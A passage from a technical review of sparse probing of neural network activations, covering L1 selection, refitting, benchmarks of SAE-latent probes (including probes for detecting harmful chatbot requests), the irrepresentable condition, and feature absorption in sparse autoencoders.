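| 3.7 | 0.2 | 147 | 13 |

The error with L1 weights is lowest at about λ = 1.94. At that strength the probe selects all ten relevant candidates and, on average, 52 irrelevant ones. Most of the irrelevant candidates barely pass the threshold, so they receive tiny weights and add little error. Raising λ to 3.7 removes nearly all of them, but it also shrinks each relevant weight by 3.7, which increases the error overall.

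Refitting reverses the comparison. At λ = 1.94, it removes the shrinkage from the weights that the 52 irrelevant candidates received by chance, and the error rises to 295. At λ = 3.7, it removes the shrinkage from the ten relevant weights, and the error falls to 13. So when the goal is to find a support, it makes sense to refit at every λ and cross-validate the refitted probes. Real candidates are correlated and many relevant weights are small, so the difference in error will rarely be so clear.

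### When there are few examples to choose with

Cross-validation becomes unreliable when there are few examples to hold out. Kantamneni and colleagues used one 80/20 split for datasets with more than 128 examples and six-fold cross-validation for those with 13 to 128. With 4 to 12 examples, they left out two at a time, and with three or fewer, they chose the setting by its score on the training examples. In the smallest datasets, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking rule.

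Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes with as few as one positive example, did not use a validation set for their main results. They shortlisted 1,024 SAE latents and fixed the L1 setting at C = 1, where C multiplies the summed loss and so corresponds to 1/λ. With C fixed, the total weight of the examples in their weighted loss grows with dataset size, while the penalty stays the same. Going from 10 positives and 10 negatives to 10 positives and 1,750 negatives makes the loss count 88 times as much relative to the penalty. Some of the benefit they attribute to extra negatives could therefore come from weaker regularisation. They also ran a version that cross-validated C, but this needed a separate pool of labelled examples, which someone with only a handful of positives would not have.

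They also asked a language model to write additional spam emails. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance usually fell, probably because the probes learned the generated emails' style. The SAE probes continued to improve. Sparse selection may therefore be possible with scarce data, but the experiment covered one easy concept, and a probe that starts from 1,024 latents is not very sparse.

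### A test on 113 datasets

Some researchers expected sparse probes to do better than dense ones when data is poor. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to them should fit less noise. Kantamneni and colleagues designed a benchmark to test this, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence implies another. They shortlisted 16 or 128 latents from SAEs on Gemma-2-9B and trained an L1 probe on each shortlist. They compared these probes with baselines that used the raw activations, including L2 logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

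The "quiver of arrows" test measures whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the baselines. For each dataset, it picks the method with the best validation AUC and records that method's test AUC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the second procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

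Adding an option can lower the average test score, because the method with the best validation score may have been lucky. Adding several SAE probes at once makes this more likely, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that it could make the SAE probes look worse. But when they compared the test scores of the best SAE probe and the best baseline directly, the baseline still scored higher on average.

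They then made the data worse in four ways:

- **Scarcity:** They reduced the training set to between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance:** They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted inputs:** On eight tasks, they tested the probes on altered inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

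Adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. With label noise or shifted inputs, the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted inputs. Results for scarcity, imbalance and noise were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

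This is strong evidence against using these SAE probes as a default classifier, but it doesn't show how much sparsity itself worsens fit, because the SAE probes used different inputs from the baselines as well as a different number of them. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE on a smaller model and found that newer types did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They add that even choosing from the network's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

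### Concepts that one latent captures

Results differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues also found which of the 128 latents with the largest mean differences predicts best by itself. The table uses the formula for the share kept to compare some of these latents with logistic regression on the last token's raw activations.

| Task | Best single latent (AUC) | Dense probe (AUC) | Share kept |
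|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 94% |
| Spam | 0.907 | 0.999 | 82% |
| Written by AI | 0.816 | 0.975 | 67% |
| Headline from Trump's presidency | 0.812 | 0.987 | 64% |

Using one latent loses between none and about a third of the dense probe's above-chance performance, depending on the concept. So accuracy need not fall when the concept is sparse in the pool, and the average loss over many concepts is a poor guide to the loss for a particular one. These losses are probably slightly understated because each latent is the best of 128.

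A high share doesn't mean the latent matches the label, either. The fake-news latent's automatic description is about conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, and some of the weaker latents seem to track accidental properties of the dataset.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a harder concept, whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with a harmful request). They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, which had different jailbreaks and also included harmless tasks that quoted harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

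A dense probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with five or more latents came close to the dense probe, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set. The sparse probes were nearly perfect on held-out prompts from the original sources but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Results were similar whether the latents were selected with an L1 penalty or by mean difference.

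A curve traced only on familiar prompts would have shown almost no loss of fit at 20 latents. Researchers should therefore measure the curve both on data like the training set and on the kinds of input the probe is meant for.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a sparse probe would be less likely to rely on misleading cues. In retrospect, they distinguish noise, which is specific to the training examples, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere. With thousands of examples, both kinds of probe can ignore noise. A limit on *k* helps with spurious correlations only if the true signal needs fewer latents than the misleading cue, and a cue such as punctuation may well have its own latent.

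They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have missed some of the relevant ones. There is some evidence of a defect in the SAE. A dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one on the raw activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the 0.048 gap to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe.

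The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading differences between the harmful and harmless prompts before training either kind of probe. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might have learned those differences and generalised worse.

### Information spread over many latents

In physics, researchers can check sparse probes against quantities they can compute exactly. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The network summarises each event in 256 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries, and an average of about 16 are active per event.

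A dense probe could predict whether the network's estimate of the direction would have a large error, with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent passed the tests for this concept. Some latents may still have predicted it well, because the tests also required a latent to keep its score after events were matched on other properties, such as brightness.

Their results for the shape of an event measure more directly how much sparsity reduces fit. They selected latents with a path algorithm related to the L1 penalty, refitted an L2 probe on those latents, and compared it with dense probes on held-out events. The table gives R² for four properties and the number of latents a sparse probe needs to reach 90% of the R² of a dense probe on all the latents.

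| Property | Dense, raw activations | Dense, all latents | Best single latent | Latents for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the two dense probes perform about equally well, so nearly all of the loss in fit comes from limiting *k*. For the concentration of charge, the SAE itself also lowers R² by 0.09. The best single latent reaches 46% of the dense latent probe's R² for duration, but only about 10% for the concentration of charge.

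A probe on 256 latents has as many inputs as a dense probe on the raw activations, so it no longer shortens the list of inputs. The numbers in the last column are upper limits because the search was greedy and a better one might find smaller supports. They also depend on the layer. In an earlier layer, 16 latents were enough for duration and 64 for the concentration of charge.

This may be partly because some of the quantities are continuous. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found 194 latents whose average activation fell steadily as the signal became noisier, but only a few were sharp enough to pass the tests individually. Together the latents seem to cover one gradual scale, which a short list would make look like a few separate detectors.

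### What sparse probes are for

One objection to these results is that the sparse probes were badly designed. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology. They used each latent's maximum over the prompt, and each raw coordinate's maximum for the baseline. That baseline is weak. In the benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes lost more than half of their wins once the baseline could combine tokens with learned weights. The Anthropic result may still hold for its own dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues did not have.

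They also discuss a positive result from Gallifant and colleagues, whose probes used every latent in the SAE. If that result holds up against stronger baselines, it would support using SAE latents as probe inputs, but not limiting the probe to a few of them.

Peng and colleagues give a more fundamental reply: these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. Detecting a known concept starts with a label such as "harmful", which a dense probe can use directly. In other tasks, the goal is to find the concept. For example, a researcher might know which headlines received the most clicks without knowing what they have in common. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for such questions because they provide a readable list of possible answers.

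Their main example is a method that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and asks a language model to describe each one. The descriptions become hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, including topic models and directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

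A latent's mistakes also matter less in this use, because a researcher who finds a concept through a latent can then label the texts for that concept directly and test whether it predicts the outcome. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can still lead to the right hypothesis, even though a classifier that relies on it would miss those headlines.

This is a persuasive account of why sparse selection can be useful despite being less accurate, but the lost accuracy still matters. If five latents keep 40% of a dense probe's performance, the five hypotheses leave much of the prediction unexplained, and readers should know that. Peng and colleagues also accept that someone could reasonably remain unconvinced if they think the most important problems involve known concepts, as monitoring a chatbot for harmful requests does.

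A reconstruction contains less total information than the original activations, and they argue that SAE probes should therefore be expected to lose on known concepts. But the SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it can make some of the remaining information easier for a linear probe to use. In the neutrino network, the dense probe on latents was slightly better than the one on raw activations for straightness, with an R² of 0.53 against 0.52 in the last layer and 0.52 against 0.49 in the earlier one.

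### Sparse probes as a check on the data

A sparse probe can also be useful for auditing, even if it doesn't have the best score. A researcher can read the descriptions of the selected latents and look for any unrelated to the concept. Smith and colleagues found this useful for cleaning their prompts and doubted that they would have noticed the problem using dense probes alone. Sparse probes are convenient for auditing, but other tools can also work. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by running a dense probe over ordinary text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

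In one case, a single latent was also less affected by wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent matched the majority verdict more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and a dense probe on raw activations matched it least often. This is consistent with the idea that a probe with fewer weights is less able to fit labeling errors.

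But the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences when scored against the majority vote, so the single latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The majority vote is also an imperfect standard, since human judges in an earlier study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

### Whether fewer candidates are easier to understand

People accept a loss of fit because they expect a smaller probe to be easier to understand. A smaller probe has fewer candidates to read about, but each one isn't necessarily clearer. In the benchmark, one latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A probe using only that latent is as sparse as possible, yet it would explain less than one using eight accurately described latents, because its description would mislead anyone who relied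 on it.

A small support can also combine things that a larger one separates. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared their SAE latents with principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. One component distinguished both clean events and noise-dominated events from the rest, with AUCs of 0.846 and 0.847. The SAE had a separate latent for each kind of event, with AUCs of 0.911 and 0.840. The single component gives a shorter description, but the two latents let a researcher examine each kind separately.

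How easy a probe is to understand depends on its weights as well as on how many candidates it uses. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, a probe identifies cats perfectly by subtracting one of its two candidates from the other, although neither represents cats. A probe with more candidates could be easier to follow if each one were evidence for the answer. Ustun and colleagues limit the number of non-zero weights and also restrict the weights to integers, so that a person can do the calculation by hand.

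To test directly whether sparser probes are easier to understand, researchers could show people probes of different sizes and ask them to predict how each one will classify new inputs. If people predict a 16-candidate probe as well as a 4-candidate one, the smaller probe fits worse without being easier to understand.

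## How correlated candidates mislead the L1 penalty

When candidates are correlated, the L1 penalty can also produce a short list that contains the wrong ones, even with unlimited data and perfect labels. Such correlation is common in networks because several neurons or latents often respond to related things.

### Near-duplicates

L1 gives no basis for choosing between exact copies, as the first toy example showed. When two candidates are nearly identical, it often keeps one and drops the other because of a tiny difference in the sample.

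Suppose two standardised candidates have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with a standardised label. With λ = 0.1 on the averaged squared loss, the L1 penalty gives the first candidate a weight of 0.70. The second candidate's correlation with the residual is then 0.79 − 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.097, which is just below λ, so its weight stays at zero. If a new sample swaps the correlations of 0.80 and 0.79, the probe uses only the second candidate, with a weight of 0.70.

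An elastic net with an L2 penalty of strength 0.5 gives weights of 0.29 and 0.27, so swapping the correlations hardly changes the probe.

More data can help L1 choose correctly between near-copies. Suppose the label equals the first candidate plus independent noise with the same variance, and the second candidate again has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. With 100 examples, the second candidate looks like the better predictor in about 24% of samples, and L1 selects it first in those samples. With 1,000 examples, this happens in about 1% of samples.

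If a neuron is not selected, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is irrelevant. This matters for lists such as those of neurons researchers have linked to hallucination.

With a weak penalty, L1 may keep both near-copies and give them weights that are hard to interpret. Hesterberg and colleagues describe data on 442 diabetes patients in which two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.90. Both enter the L1 solution only when the penalty is weak, and as it weakens further, their weights grow quickly in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Small changes in the data can change such weights a lot. In a probe, one of two similar latents could get a large negative weight, and a reader might wrongly take that latent as evidence against the concept.

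### A blended candidate

Near-copies carry almost the same information, but L1 can also select a candidate that mixes relevant candidates with something unrelated.

Let x₁, x₂ and e be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The label is y = x₁ + x₂. The pool contains x₁, x₂ and a third candidate,

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e.

The variance of x₃ is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, so all three candidates are on the same scale. Weights of (1, 1, 0) predict the label perfectly, which makes x₃ unnecessary.

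With unlimited data, an L1 probe minimises half the expected squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Since x₁ and x₂ have identical roles, they receive the same weight, *a*. Let *b* be the weight of x₃. The probe's error is

y − u = s(x₁ + x₂) − (b/3)e, where s = 1 − a − 2b/3.

Here s is the part of x₁ and x₂ that the score u leaves out. Because x₁, x₂ and e are independent with variance 1, half the expected squared error is

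½(2s² + b²/9) = s² + b²/18.

Substituting a = 1 − s − 2b/3 into the penalty gives

λ(2a + b) = λ(2 − 2s − b/3).

The total therefore separates into one part for s and one for b:

(s² − 2λs) + (b²/18 − λb/3) + 2λ.

The first bracket is lowest at s = λ and the second at b = 3λ, so a = 1 − λ − 2λ = 1 − 3λ.

This solution is valid while *a* is positive, that is, when λ is below 1/3. Once λ reaches 1/3, only x₃ remains. Its covariance with the label is 4/3, so soft-thresholding gives it a weight of 4/3 − λ, which reaches zero at λ = 4/3.

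| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

No positive λ selects x₁ and x₂ without x₃. If a probe uses only x₁ and x₂, giving x₃ a small weight *b* allows the other two weights to fall by 2*b*/3 each. This lowers the total penalty by λ*b*/3, while the noise from e adds only *b*²/18 to the loss. For a small enough *b*, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises.

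Exact search finds the correct pair, x₁ and x₂, at *k* = 2, with an R² of 1. At *k* = 1 it picks x₃, which has an R² of 0.89, against 0.50 for x₁ or x₂. Greedy selection also starts with x₃ but cannot drop it afterward, so its best pair has an R² of only 0.90. Any L0 penalty below 1/9 per non-zero weight selects the correct pair. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the pair, and it is the L1 penalty that prevents its recovery.

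### What the blend might mean

Suppose the label rates how unpleasant a message is, x₁ measures anger and x₂ measures profanity. The third candidate responds to both, and to something unrelated, such as words in capitals. At λ = 0.5, the probe uses only the third candidate. Someone who treats its weight as evidence about the network might conclude that the network has a single unit for unpleasantness, although the pool contains separate units for anger and profanity.

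That conclusion could still be right, because the network might compute unpleasantness in x₃ and use it later, with the capitals as a minor defect. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are the correct answer only because they generate the label, which doesn't show what the network's later layers use. To find out, the researcher has to inspect what activates x₃ and intervene on it.

Blended candidates can also come from the way the pool was built, because an SAE's own sparsity penalty can produce latents that mix concepts.

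### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when L1 can recover the correct support. Their theory assumes that the label is a weighted sum of some of the candidates plus noise, and calls those candidates relevant. The condition for L1 to recover them is about how well the relevant candidates can imitate each irrelevant one:

1. Regress the irrelevant candidate on all the relevant ones.
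2. Multiply each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant candidate's true weight.
3. Add up the results and take the absolute value.

The value must be below 1 for every irrelevant candidate. In matrix form, the condition is

|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(w₁)| < 1,

where C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant candidates, C₂₁ contains those between irrelevant and relevant candidates, and w₁ contains the true weights of the relevant ones. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently found a similar condition, known as neighbourhood stability, in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, which uses L1 to find dependencies between variables.

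In the example, regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3. Both true weights are positive, so the value is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which breaks the condition.

Whether the condition holds depends on the label as well as the pool, so L1 can select the right candidates for one concept and the wrong ones for another from the same pool. If the label were x₁ − x₂, the value would be 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and L1 would select the correct pair, with weights 1 − λ and −(1 − λ).

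The condition can fail even when all pairwise correlations are low, because their total matters. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) gives an example with four relevant candidates that are uncorrelated with one another and a fifth, irrelevant candidate that has the same correlation ρ with each. If the four true weights have the same sign, the value is 4ρ, so the condition fails once ρ reaches 0.25. With 25 relevant candidates, the limit would be only 0.04. A researcher who looks only for highly correlated pairs would miss this problem.

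These results are for squared loss. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (Fan, Ke and Wang, 2016) describes an extension to other losses that replaces the covariances with the second derivatives of the loss. For a logistic probe, this gives more weight to examples the probe is uncertain about, so correlations near the class boundary matter most.

A researcher can't check the condition directly, because that requires already knowing which candidates are relevant. *Sparsistent Model Discovery* (Tod, Both and Kusters, 2021) suggests using the selected support in place of the true one. A value above 1 is then a reason for caution, but the paper points out that a value below 1 doesn't prove the support is correct. In the three-candidate example, suppose L1 has selected x₃ alone. Regressing x₁ or x₂ on x₃ gives a coefficient of 2/3, so the wrong support passes the check.

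### Why more data may not help

The three-candidate calculation already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more examples of the same kind can't change its result. More examples only bring the estimated covariances closer to the true ones, and here the true covariances cause the problem. Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of candidates, the probability that some λ gives the correct support can approach 1 only if the condition holds. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-dimensional Data*, likewise explain that adjusting λ as the data grows does not overcome a violation of the condition.

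More data does help if the condition holds with some margin. Zhao and Yu show that the probability of selecting the correct support then quickly approaches 1, provided that λ grows at a suitable rate. If the loss is summed over examples, λ has to grow faster than √*n* to exclude chance correlations, but more slowly than *n* to keep relevant candidates. With normally distributed noise and some further conditions, the number of candidates can even grow almost exponentially with the number of examples. The size of the pool is therefore less of an obstacle than strong correlations between relevant and irrelevant candidates.

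Recovering the full support also requires the relevant weights to be large enough, a requirement called the minimum-signal or beta-min condition. Gauraha and Parui explain that the irrepresentable condition prevents L1 from selecting irrelevant candidates, while the minimum-signal condition prevents it from missing relevant ones.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 uncorrelated, standardised candidates and noise with variance 1. With 1,000 examples, λ has to be about 0.14 on the averaged loss to exclude nearly all the irrelevant candidates. L1 will usually also exclude a relevant candidate whose weight is well below 0.14. With 100,000 examples, the threshold falls to about 0.014. More data therefore helps L1 select weak relevant candidates, but it doesn't fix a violation of the irrepresentable condition.

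### A weaker guarantee

L1 can still be useful when the irrepresentable condition fails. Meinshausen and Yu prove that, under weaker conditions, the L1 weights approach the true weights as the amount of data grows. L1 then keeps the important candidates with high probability, along with a limited number of irrelevant ones that have very small weights. In the table at λ = 0.01, for example, x₁ and x₂ each have a weight of 0.97, while x₃ has 0.03. Dropping candidates with tiny weights and refitting would recover the correct pair.

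This guarantee requires that no small set of candidates be close to linearly dependent. Exact copies violate this condition, and very near copies can too. The guarantee also requires λ to be small enough to leave the true weights nearly intact, but a researcher who wants a short list usually raises λ. In the three-candidate example, raising λ to 0.5 removes both relevant candidates and keeps the irrelevant one.

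It may be better to start with a weak penalty, accept a longer list of candidates, and then shorten it by refitting or exact search. In the example, even keeping the two largest L1 weights gives the correct pair for any λ below 1/6. At higher values of λ, x₃ has the largest weight.

### False discoveries early on the path

Irrelevant candidates can enter the probe while relevant ones are still missing, even when the candidates are uncorrelated in the population. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) studies this problem. The lasso path is the sequence of solutions as λ decreases.

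This can happen even without any noise in the labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 independent, standardised candidates are relevant, each with a true weight of 1. In a sample of 1,000 examples, unrelated candidates have chance correlations of about 0.03. An irrelevant candidate's chance correlations with the 100 relevant ones combine to give it a covariance with the label of about 0.32 in either direction. The largest of the 900 such covariances is typically slightly above 1, which is the average covariance between a relevant candidate and the label.

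Some irrelevant candidates therefore look as strong as typical relevant ones at the start of the path. Fitting the relevant candidates would remove this effect, but L1 shrinks their weights, so part of their contribution stays in the residual, and irrelevant candidates can correlate with it by chance. A strict λ does not guarantee that the first few candidates are all relevant, especially when the concept depends on many relevant candidates.

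Correlation makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 200 candidates, of which 10 were relevant. They gave every pair of candidates the same correlation and raised it in steps from 0 to 0.95, running 200 simulations at each step. As the correlation rose, irrelevant candidates entered the path earlier and L1 recovered the exact support less often, even though the noise variance was only 0.3 and the signal variance was at least 40.

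The irrepresentable condition holds in this simulation, but only narrowly when the correlation is high. With ten relevant candidates and a common correlation *r*, the condition requires 10*r*/(1 + 9*r*) to be below 1. This quantity is 0.91 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.99 at *r* = 0.9, so small chance correlations in a sample can push it above 1. Unlike in the three-candidate example, enough data would correct the selection.

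### An experiment with correlated concepts

The theory describes regressions with a known answer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied known concepts in language models. They generated sentences from a grammar, which gave them exact labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and used about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data from 0 to 1 by including more sentences with both properties. The two properties were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

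A simple example shows why this separation matters. Suppose a unit adds equal signals for positive sentiment and science. If the two properties have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the unit's correlation with sentiment is 0.97. In test data where the properties are independent, it falls to 0.71. Another unit that tracks only sentiment, with some noise, might have a correlation of 0.89 in both datasets. Selecting by training fit would favour the first unit, although the second is better on the test data.

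Mueller and colleagues trained dense probes and several types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they measured how strongly the label correlated on test data with a probe's score or with the best single latent. Dense probes performed stably until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.5, then declined, but they generally remained the best method up to about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations, stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. Moderate correlation between concepts therefore does not necessarily make a probe unreliable, though these results come from a grammar with four concepts, which is much simpler than ordinary text.

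Each concept was spread over many SAE latents, although most latents were useful for predicting only one concept. The performance of probes restricted to *k* latents usually levelled off at about ten latents, but with one type of SAE it was still rising at 50. Selecting only one or two latents would therefore miss many others that respond to the same concept.

Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of choosing *k* candidates in Pythia-70M. Ranking by L1 probe weights did better at low *k*, but ranking by mean difference generally overtook it between *k* = 5 and *k* = 10. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite order on neurons, with mean difference slightly ahead at *k* = 1 and L1 ahead at *k* = 8. The studies used different data and scores, and Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many more features. Neither ranking seems reliably better at a given *k*. Mueller and colleagues describe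 the crossover only in general terms and do not relate it to the strength of the correlation, so it is weak evidence about which method works better when concepts are correlated.

Latents that looked separate in these tests still affected several concepts when changed. Mueller and colleagues raised the top latent for each concept and measured the ratio of its effect on that concept to its total effect on unrelated ones. For standard SAEs on Pythia-70M, trained with a correlation of 0.1, the ratio averaged 0.29, so the total unrelated effect was typically much larger than the intended one. Raising the correlation to 0.9 left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.31. Correlated training data is therefore not the main explanation for these side effects, and removing the correlation might not prevent them.

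### Which remedies work

The elastic net helps with near-copies, but it can give a blended candidate more weight. In the three-candidate example with λ = 0.1, adding an L2 penalty of 0.1 changes the weights from (0.7, 0.7, 0.3) to about (0.52, 0.52, 0.49). The blend represents both parts of the label, so shifting weight to it reduces the sum of squared weights. Fan and colleagues found that the elastic net and SCAD, the penalty that levels off for large weights, also failed to recover the correct support when candidates were highly correlated.

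A researcher can also group these very highly correlated near-copies and report the whole group, which avoids choosing arbitrarily between its members. But even a perfect grouping does not fix the three-candidate example. If x₁ and x₂ form one group and x₃ forms another, the group lasso penalty for equal weights *a* on x₁ and x₂ is λ√2 × √(2*a*²) = 2λ*a*. This equals the L1 penalty, so the weights are still 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3.

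Adaptive penalty weights, as in the adaptive lasso, can correct the selection if the first fit is good enough. In the example, a dense probe with an L2 penalty of 0.1 gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.66 each and x₃ a weight of 0.42. Making the L1 penalty inversely proportional to these weights lowers the irrepresentable value from 1.33 to 0.84, so L1 can find the correct pair. But with an L2 penalty of 1, the first fit gives weights of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.43. The adaptive penalty is then smallest for x₃, and the irrepresentable value rises to 1.6. This is a risk for probes with more candidates than examples, because they often need a strong L2 penalty.

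Tod and colleagues used L1 to recover equations of physics from data and found that adaptive weights can either lower or raise the irrepresentable value. One test had 12 possible terms for an equation that describes waves. Although the data had no noise, ordinary L1 selected a wrong term at every λ, and the irrepresentable value was 1.69. Adaptive weights reduced the value almost to zero and made it possible to recover the right equation. For a different equation with 36 possible terms and 1% noise, adaptive weights raised the value from 1.38 to 1.77.

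Tod and colleagues handled the second case by repeating the adaptive fit many times with random changes to each term's penalty. They kept only terms that appeared in at least 90% of the fits, over a range of λ chosen to limit the expected number of false selections to two. This recovered the equation. The method is promising for correlated latents too, but it can discard both of two near-copies. If one appears in half of the fits and the other appears in the rest, neither passes the threshold. Counting how often any member of a group appears would avoid this.

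Another approach is to remove the correlation before fitting. Fan and colleagues estimate a few factors that many candidates share, subtract them from the candidates, and apply the penalty to what remains. The factors stay in the model without a penalty. This recovered the correct support in their simulations even with highly correlated candidates. It suits a pool in which, for example, text length affects thousands of latents. But a shared factor may be the concept itself. In the three-candidate example, the strongest shared factor explains 97% of the label's variance, so subtracting it would leave almost nothing for the candidates to explain. What remains of a latent may also be harder to name than the latent itself.

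A researcher can also add examples on which the blend differs most from the sum of anger and profanity. In the story about unpleasant messages, these are calm, polite messages in capitals and angry, profane messages without capitals. If such examples raise the variance of e above 8 while x₁ and x₂ stay the same, and the researcher standardises the candidates again, the irrepresentable value falls below 1 and L1 can select the correct pair. Without standardising, x₃ keeps a small weight at every λ below 1/3, because its coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are still 2/3. Choosing these examples requires knowing or guessing what else the blended candidate responds to.

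## When the candidates were themselves made by a sparsity penalty

When the candidates are SAE latents, the sparsity penalty used to train the SAE has already shaped the pool. A later probe can select latents and add them together, but it can't select a direction that the SAE never learned. An apparent failure of the probe's penalty may therefore be caused by the SAE's penalty.

In symbols, the loss of the original SAE design for an activation vector x is

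‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with x̂ = b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ,

where aⱼ is the value of latent *j*, dⱼ is its direction, usually of length 1, and b is a constant vector. TopK SAEs replace the L1 term with a limit on the number of active latents. Neither version uses labels, so a latent matches a concept only if that happens to be a cheap way to rebuild the activations.

### Absorption

The word "short" starts with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction h, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is s + h for "short" and s for other words that start with S.

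An SAE with one latent for s and one for h uses both to reconstruct the activation for "short", each with value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Suppose a second SAE has a latent for "short" with direction (s + h)/√2, which also has length 1. That latent alone reconstructs the activation with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty whether the penalty is on the sum of the latents' values (1.41 instead of 2) or on the number of active latents (one instead of two).

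For this to work, the S latent has to stay inactive on "short". An encoder with the weights s − h does this because it gives 1 for s and 0 for s + h. The latent then fires on words that start with S, except "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one.

Absorption depends on one concept implying the other. If "short" sometimes occurred without the S, the merged latent would wrongly add s then. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with four known features, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The common feature's latent then fired on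 only 20 of every 25 inputs that had the feature, a recall of 80%. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

#### First letters in a language model

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per layer. For each letter, they trained a dense probe on the activations at the word and found the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. Using a 1-sparse probe to select the latent gave similar results. The dense probes outperformed the letter latents of every SAE.

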